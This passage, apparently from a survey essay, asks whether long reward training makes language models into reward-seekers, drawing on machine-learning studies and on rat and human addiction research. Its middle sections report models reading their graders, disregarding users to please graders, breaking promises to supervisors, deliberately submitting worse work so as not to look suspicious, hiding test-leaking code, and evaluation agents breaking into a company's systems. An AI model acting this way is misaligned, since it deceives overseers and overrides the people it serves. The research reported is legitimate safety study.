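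The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same first half of the longest run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered that prediction to 74%, while the S-curve gave 64.5% either way. The power law would therefore have supported premise 2 at the halfway point, wrongly, as the next 50,000 GPU-hours showed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that the ceiling of an S-curve cannot be identified reliably until a run is long enough to level off. Its runs were long enough only for the smallest models, with 20 million parameters. For those models, the ceiling could be predicted from how well they predicted text before reward training, so the starting policy apparently affected the final level as well as the speed.

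### When a model stops exploring

A success rate can level off because the model is as good as it can be, or because it has stopped trying anything new. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the second happened in 11 models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming with no term in the objective to preserve entropy, the randomness of a model's choices. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. After 800 updates, both figures were above 90%.

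For each model, a simple formula linked the success rate R to the entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The formula predicts a ceiling of R = b − a, reached when H is zero. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward.

Reward can raise entropy as well as lower it. Suppose the office robot has two actions and chooses the better one 10% of the time. As reward raises that share to 50%, the robot becomes less predictable. Above 50%, further reward makes it more predictable. More generally, entropy falls when the actions that earn more than average are the ones the policy already favours. This was true for most of training in the experiments, because the models' most probable answers tended to be the better ones.

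To test whether the loss of entropy was holding the models back, Cui and colleagues restricted the updates that reduced it most. One version ignored some of the tokens responsible, and another penalised changes to them. Both kept entropy higher and made the models better at mathematics, whereas adding the usual bonus for randomness didn't work. The policy at the earlier plateau was therefore not reward-optimal, although the training curve alone couldn't have shown this.

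In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, entropy fell almost identically with a small and a large batch, but the model trained with the large batch did much better on a separate mathematics test, so entropy isn't the whole explanation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens in answers that scored better than average, and controls it by weighting those tokens differently.

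A model can also lose the ability to solve a particular problem. Suppose it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, and training allows 16 attempts on each of ten passes through the data. If nothing else changes, it will fail all 160 attempts about 85% of the time, and reward will then never strengthen the correct solution. Meanwhile, updates on other problems may make that solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that models lose rare solutions in this way. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers.) Zhou proposes keeping the model close to its starting policy on problems where it rarely succeeds. In tests with three random seeds, this improved both the success rate on single attempts and the number of problems solved with many attempts.

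### Whether reward adds to what the base model could do

To find out whether reward training teaches a model anything new, researchers give the trained model and its base model the same number of attempts and compare how many problems each solves. Allowing many attempts can reveal rare successes, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

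Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in a set of school mathematics. The base model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning, and the trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning.

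The study also compared six learning algorithms by measuring how far each one's single-attempt success rate fell short of the base model's success rate with 256 attempts. The gaps differed only slightly. The six included PPO, whose critic estimates how much credit each token deserves, and GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit. The method of credit assignment made little difference, as the convergence argument would suggest. But all six fell well short of the base model's 256-attempt score, so they can't have reached the maximum.

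Supporters of longer training point to ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL found lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but plateaus on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the ProRL team's objection that earlier studies had often stopped after a few hundred steps. This objection is an example of the weak form of the convergence argument.

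ProRL penalised the model for moving away from a reference policy, but from time to time it replaced that reference with a newer version of the model. The formula for the penalised optimum shows why this matters. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, then after n rounds the policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(n · r(a)/β).

With β at 0.3, the office robot put its can back on the floor 17% of the time. After a second round of training, it would do so only 0.7% of the time, but it would still take the left route twice as often as the right one. Longer training of this kind removes habits that reduce reward, but keeps the starting policy's preferences among behaviors that don't.

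Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, so by this definition a base model can solve any problem whose answer fits within its output limit, unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed with an astronomically large number of attempts, so in practice the dispute is about how many attempts a solution takes.

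*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after reward training than its base model did with 16, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. But a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average will fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time, so the base model may already have had those abilities. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a stricter test. A model trained with a modified objective solved three problems from a mathematics competition that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved in 4,096 attempts each. It also solved every problem that those two solved. GRPO had therefore not reached the limit of what reward training could do from that starting point.

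Networks can often represent solutions that reward training doesn't find. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reward solved only a modest share of them. But after two base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate a stronger model's worked answers, they could solve 59% and 66% of the problems they had previously failed. The comparison is uneven because imitation provides information that reward doesn't, but it does show that network size alone doesn't explain the plateau.

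Few groups can afford to test whether a much longer run would help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. Its trained version solved 19, none of them among the ten that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. The team acknowledges that 30 problems are not many and that it didn't try ProRL's method. Cancelling was a sensible way to save money, but the longer run could have changed the team's mind.

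### More than one way to solve a problem

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reward training can increase or reduce the number of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, the models did better than before training when given one attempt per problem, but worse when given 1,024. On a planning task, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one programming test. On many other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse after the same mathematics training.

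The Qwen model used fewer different methods per question after training. Across 240 questions, with 16 answers to each before and after training, the average fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may be new, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

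Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that without a penalty for leaving the starting policy, training ends with only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. With a penalty that shrinks towards zero, the model keeps the strategies that training favours most, in their original proportions. The robot's routes to the bin had the same two outcomes. The theorem also shows that a model that has reached the maximum in training may lose its ability to do a new task if that task resembles the training tasks but needs a strategy that they didn't reward.

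This counts against premise 3, but the proof assumes that the model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed and that training problems don't interfere with each other. Real networks meet neither condition exactly. The experiments also lasted only 200 steps, so they can't show how many of these differences would persist in a run as long as Khatri's.

### Cheating and the pursuit of reward

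A model's success rate doesn't show what it is trying to achieve. Turner claimed in 2022 that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward. Language models often cheat on their tasks, and many people have taken this as a refutation. Turner replied in December 2025 that most of this cheating is specification gaming, which a model can do without being a reward optimizer.

Turner points to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The last one let the model edit its own reward function, and by his count it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This fits his view that models don't seek to tamper with their reward, but the model was much less capable than those of 2026. Tampering is also only one way to pursue reward. Turner accepts that a model could choose its actions because they earn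 reward without tampering with anything, and says that there is no reliable test for this.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He used to think that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began to pursue it early in training, which seemed unlikely because an untrained agent has no concept of reward. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes thinks about reward when it succeeds, training can strengthen that habit. Turner therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may learn from their training text that clever AIs want reward, and act that way themselves.

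His revised view gives path dependence a larger role, since the same reward could affect two models differently if only one of them had been trained on text about reward-seeking AI.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To refute this, a model would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in a wide range of situations, without having learned this from instructions or examples. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it. Because of this last condition, a model that openly sacrificed the task to give its grader whatever the grader rewarded would meet his definition of a reward optimizer without refuting his prediction.

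### What models write about their graders

Some models write about reward while they work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that copies of o3 saved during its training often looked for the program that graded them and read it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from both organisations, tested these copies in situations designed to reveal an interest in graders. The copies reasoned about the grader in about 30% of cases and acted to satisfy it in about 40%. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

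Højmark and colleagues also collect examples from Anthropic's models. A version of Claude Mythos that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This experiment is better evidence than written reasoning because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

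A model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. As Turner points out, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may just be using "reward" to mean doing well. It may be repeating what it has read about AI systems, or it may want reward as a means to something else. A model can also act on what it expects a grader to reward without writing about it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

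To avoid relying on models' written reasoning, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about their graders and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewarded one programming style, such as using double quotation marks, while users preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. The more the two copies follow their graders' supposed preferences, the more the model is a reward-seeker. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't be imitating behaviour they read about there.

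The measure is the gap in log-odds,

Δ = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), p₁ is how often the model uses the style when the grader is supposed to like it, and p₂ is how often it does so when the other party is supposed to like it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the developer or the user. The test mostly identified the right one, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

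They then applied the test to four copies of o3 from different stages of reward training, before any safety training. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

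In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

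The log-odds gap between the conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A model that cared only about finishing tasks would have broken its promise in both conditions, and an honest model would have kept it in both. In the second condition, the late copy gave up the task 91% of the time for what it believed the grader rewarded, which looks like the choice by which Turner defines a reward optimizer. The 91% alone would prove little, because the early copy made the same choice 76% of the time and still kept its promise 60% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded breaking it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions, so the evidence that suggests reward-seeking is the growing difference between them. The late copy didn't try to tamper with its reward, so Turner's prediction stands.

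This is among the best evidence that longer reward training moves a large language model towards pursuing reward. It fits the mechanism in *Physics of RL*, where reasoning about the grader spreads because it helps on many tasks. Later copies might also have been better at absorbing the documents or at remembering them during long reasoning, but the researchers found neither explanation sufficient to explain the result.

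The results can't show whether another learner would have ended up the same way. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks and rewards it used to train o3, and there is no second o3 that learned from the same rewards with a different starting policy or method of credit assignment. The closest available comparison is between two other models that outside researchers had trained to cheat. On one feature of programming style, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The two models started from different policies and were still far apart in their final tendency to follow the grader, though their training may also have differed in other ways.

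Højmark and colleagues think more varied training may not solve the problem. A coin at the end of a level stops being a useful guide once the coin moves. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward always earns the reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change. The same is true of a model that wants to do the task well, provided that the graders reward good work, so the two can tie, as the robot's two motives did.

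### Interest in the score outside training

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, in its intermediate submissions the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In June 2026, it reported that its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended on whether it counted the cheating as success or failure. This behaviour fits a model that pursues high scores, but also one that has learned to complete tasks by any available means.

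A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. If METR's reading is right, the agents' interest in scorers had carried over from training to an evaluation, where the score isn't necessarily a training reward and may have no effect on the network. That interest would be a value in the sense of premise 4, but METR had to infer it from what the agents wrote and did. There was also no comparable group of agents with a different starting policy or different rewards, so the case can't show whether the interest came from the reward, from text about AI that the agents were trained on before reward training, or from a habit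 that happened to succeed early on.

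## What animals and people show

Both sides of the argument appeal to animals and people, who also learn from reward, though their brains probably don't assign credit by plain backpropagation. Opponents of the convergence argument reason that if long training on reward made a learner maximise it, adults would pursue whatever triggers the brain's reward signal most strongly, and most adults don't. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner remarks that if reward were guaranteed to become a person's goal, their own learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict. He thinks people come to care about things like their dogs, and that because of these values they don't want to become someone who lives for reward alone.

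Turner makes a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, but it didn't produce people who mainly try to spread their genes. So selecting for something doesn't guarantee a creature that pursues it. But natural selection works across generations and is still going on, so a defender of the convergence argument can reply that it hasn't reached its limit either.

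Turner's own exploration argument implies that the inference about drugs is weakest for people who have never taken any. The informative cases are animals and people that have taken drugs.

### Working for a reward and choosing it

The classic evidence for convergence is James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 report that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. These rats resemble an office robot that has found its reward button. But their lever pressing doesn't show whether they would choose the current over something else.

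Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, found that the reward rats work hardest for can differ from the one they choose. They trained 29 rats to press a lever for intravenous cocaine on some days and for water sweetened with saccharin on others. When they raised the number of presses per reward until the rats gave up, the rats were willing to make about twice as many presses for cocaine. But when the same rats had to choose between the two, only five preferred cocaine. Cocaine is a stimulant, and the accumulated doses had made the rats more active. When the researchers repeated the effort test on other rats with a ten-minute pause after each reward, the difference disappeared.

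*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reported the original choice experiment. Each day, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty tried a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever twice each, then made eight choices between them. Overall, 94% preferred saccharin, and the preference was clear by the second day. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, didn't reverse the preference. Neither did delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds or requiring eight presses for either reward instead of two.

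Lenoir and colleagues also compared measurements from 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, much more than sweet drinks did. If the dopamine level there is the reward, most of these rats were choosing the smaller reward. A defender of maximisation can answer that this dopamine level is the wrong measure. The researchers suggest that sweetness might produce a stronger response in the cells that receive the dopamine, that other brain signals might outweigh the dopamine signal, or that cocaine is also stressful. But if a defender calls whatever the rats choose the larger reward, no choice could count as evidence against maximisation.

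Several theories of addiction predict that animals will eventually prefer cocaine to every other reward. Normally, the prediction error δ falls to zero once an animal predicts a reward correctly. Suppose cocaine acts on dopamine directly and keeps δ at or above some minimum D, however highly the animal already values the drug. With a learning rate η, each dose raises the animal's estimate of cocaine's value by at least ηD. If η is 0.1 and D is 1, the estimate will reach that of a sweet drink worth 5 within 50 doses. In experiments by Cantin and colleagues, one group of 12 rats had taken about 1,300 doses and still chose cocaine in only about 10% of trials. This result counts against the idea that exposure alone makes cocaine irresistible, but it doesn't rule out every such theory, because a much smaller η or D would fit it.

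The same experiments are also evidence against lasting effects of early habits. Lenoir and colleagues first trained 24 rats with a reward only on the cocaine lever, until they reliably preferred it. When the other lever began to deliver saccharin, most of the rats switched within ten days, and only two still preferred cocaine. Another 11 rats had taken cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days and had more than tripled their daily intake. After ten days of choices, none of them preferred cocaine. Most rats thus ended up making the same choice despite very different histories, as the weak form of the convergence argument predicts.

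Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of their laboratory's choice experiments and found that 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine. The share stayed below 15% even among the heaviest past users. Most rats preferred sweet water, but they became indifferent when it required about eight times as many lever presses as cocaine. Monkeys may differ from rats, since Lenoir and colleagues cite a study in which every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet when both required the same effort.

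### How many drug users become dependent

For people, the closest evidence comes from surveys. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos et al., 2010) estimated how likely Americans who had ever used a drug were to become dependent on it, using a sample that included 15,918 users of nicotine, 28,907 of alcohol, 7,389 of cannabis and 2,259 of cocaine. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users of Alcohol, Nicotine, Cannabis* (Cougle, Hakes et al., 2016) used the same national survey to estimate how many recent users had been dependent in the past year. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the 2010 paper, with the ten-year estimates as quoted by Drug Policy Facts, and the last two come from the 2016 paper.

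| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life | Dependent in past year, among past-year users | Dependent in past year, among weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 23.9% | 49.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 17.0% |

Most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it, which fits Turner's view, but someone who tries it twice has had very little training. About half of weekly users become dependent, although that estimate rests on only 58 people. Nicotine is the best case for a defender of the convergence argument. The share of nicotine users who become dependent within ten years of first use is close to the share for cocaine, but the lifetime share is more than three times as high. Cougle and colleagues found that a third of weekly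 smokers who weren't dependent at the first interview had become dependent by the second, about three years later.

These figures don't show that more use causes all of the extra dependence. Dependence also makes people use a drug more often, so dependent people are bound to be common among weekly users. A lifetime figure still counts people who were dependent but later stopped, so it can only rise with time. Dependence also falls well short of what Turner calls reward optimization, because a dependent smoker may find it very hard to stop and still care more about her children than about cigarettes.

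Cantin and colleagues describe a survey of American soldiers who had used heroin heavily in Vietnam, some of them until they were physically dependent. About 90% stopped when they came home. Similarly, over years of use, fewer than 10% of Parkinson's patients develop an addiction-like overuse of dopamine-raising medicines. Both cases are confounded. The soldiers left behind the cheap supply, the stress and the surroundings in which they had learned to use heroin, so they might have kept the disposition to use it but no longer been in situations that triggered it. The patients had lost many of their dopamine neurons, and the medicine partly made up for that loss.

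### Habits that outlast a reward

The rats that gave up cocaine adapted when a better reward became available. A different experiment tests whether an animal will keep working for a reward it no longer wants. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and either feed it pellets until it is full or make it ill after it eats them. They return it to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less.

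The psychologist Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that after moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, but after long training, they tend to keep pressing. More training on the same reward therefore made them less responsive to its value. This counts against the expectation that long training produces an agent that chooses actions by the reward they will bring.

A learner with a Q-table would behave similarly. If its entry for pressing is 1, becoming ill after eating somewhere else won't change that entry, and the learner doesn't get the experience that would correct it during the test. If every press brought a pellet that made the learner ill, for a reward of −1, a step size of 0.5 would lower the entry to 0 after one press and to −0.5 after two. So the experiment shows that a habit can persist after the reward changes until the learner has new experience,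 but not that it would survive further training.

Psychologists have struggled to produce the same effect in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer training didn't make them more likely to press it. Two of the other attempts copied a 2009 experiment, the only published success at the time. In that experiment, people who had trained for three days kept responding for a snack they had just eaten their fill of.

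Later attempts to repeat that success also failed, but many participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack after just one day of training, perhaps because habits form very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Among 107 students trained for one day or three, the length of training made no difference, and most stopped responding for the losing outcome. Those who continued had often misunderstood the instructions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing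 it.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game on people's own phones that did produce more habitual behaviour after longer training. But the most engaged players were more likely to respond to the change in value, although they had collected more rewards. Long training may also form habits that people can usually override. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed an old habit when they had to respond very quickly but acted on their current goals when they had more time.

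These failures weaken the human evidence for lasting dispositions, but they come from hours or days of training on simple tasks. They can't show how firmly decades of practice fix a habit, and they don't test deeper attachments, such as caring about a dog.

### Whether people maximise reward after all

The simplest objection to Turner's inference is that some people travel a long way for drugs. Turner accepts that some people strongly value reward for its own sake and many value it weakly. He calls this the strongest evidence he knows of that trained agents might come to want reward, but he doesn't expect reward to be their main motive.

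A stronger objection is that a reward maximiser with good foresight might refuse drugs too. Suppose an ordinary life brings a reward of 1 per step, while taking a drug brings 10 immediately and lowers every later reward to 0.8. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the ordinary life is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and taking the drug is worth 10 + 0.99 × 80 = 89.2, so a maximiser refuses. With γ at 0.9, the values are 10 and 17.2, so a maximiser takes the drug. A person who avoids cocaine because it would ruin her health and career could therefore be maximising reward over a long horizon.

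Turner's explanation also relies on foresight, but the loss she foresees is that the drug would make her stop caring about her dog. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to offer her a drug that ended this attachment but gave lasting reward without harming her health or reducing her income. A reward maximiser would take it. Nobody can run this experiment, but foresight is a less plausible explanation for the rats, which preferred saccharin after a day or two.

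The answer also depends on what counts as reward. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were reward, this would be the kind of choice he uses to define a reward optimizer. He doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's prediction error, though he says he doesn't know how the two are related. They do seem to differ, since a familiar pizza still tastes good when it brings no surprise. In any case, a reward maximizer would try to collect reward, not prediction errors.

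The brain's reward can also change. In *Sugar Overconsumption during Adolescence Selectively Alters Motivation and Reward Function*, eight adolescent rats had free access to saccharin water for 16 days, and as adults they were less motivated to work for it than rats that had drunk only plain water. The early exposure may have had this lasting effect by making sweetness less rewarding. In that case the two groups no longer had the same reward, and the convergence argument doesn't predict that they would behave alike. People may also have fears and attachments that don't come from reward learning. If the fear of death is largely innate, it can keep someone away from a dangerous drug whatever they have learned from reward.

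Finally, a lifetime is short. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years has about 1.7 billion seconds to learn, and people make most of the choices that shape their lives, such as whom to marry, only a few times. The human case therefore can't refute the strong form of the convergence argument, which concerns the limit. It is better evidence against the claim that any capable learner must become a reward optimizer within a realistic amount of training, because people are capable learners, reward has shaped them for decades, and most of them don't seem to put it above everything else. This evidence depends on not counting every satisfaction as reward.

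Studies of animals and people can't show whether a different learning rule would have given people other values, because that requires comparing two learners with the same rewards and experiences but different ways of assigning credit. A rat and a person differ in their rewards, senses and surroundings as well as in their brains, and a language model differs from both in all these ways. Even the 16 rats that preferred cocaine don't provide this comparison, because cocaine may have been more rewarding to them from the start. They didn't simply dislike saccharin, since they drank as much of it as the other rats when it was the only thing on offer. Experimenters can give two artificial networks the same reward and change only the learning rule, but an animal's brain both computes the reward and learns from it, and nobody knows how to replace one process without affecting the other.
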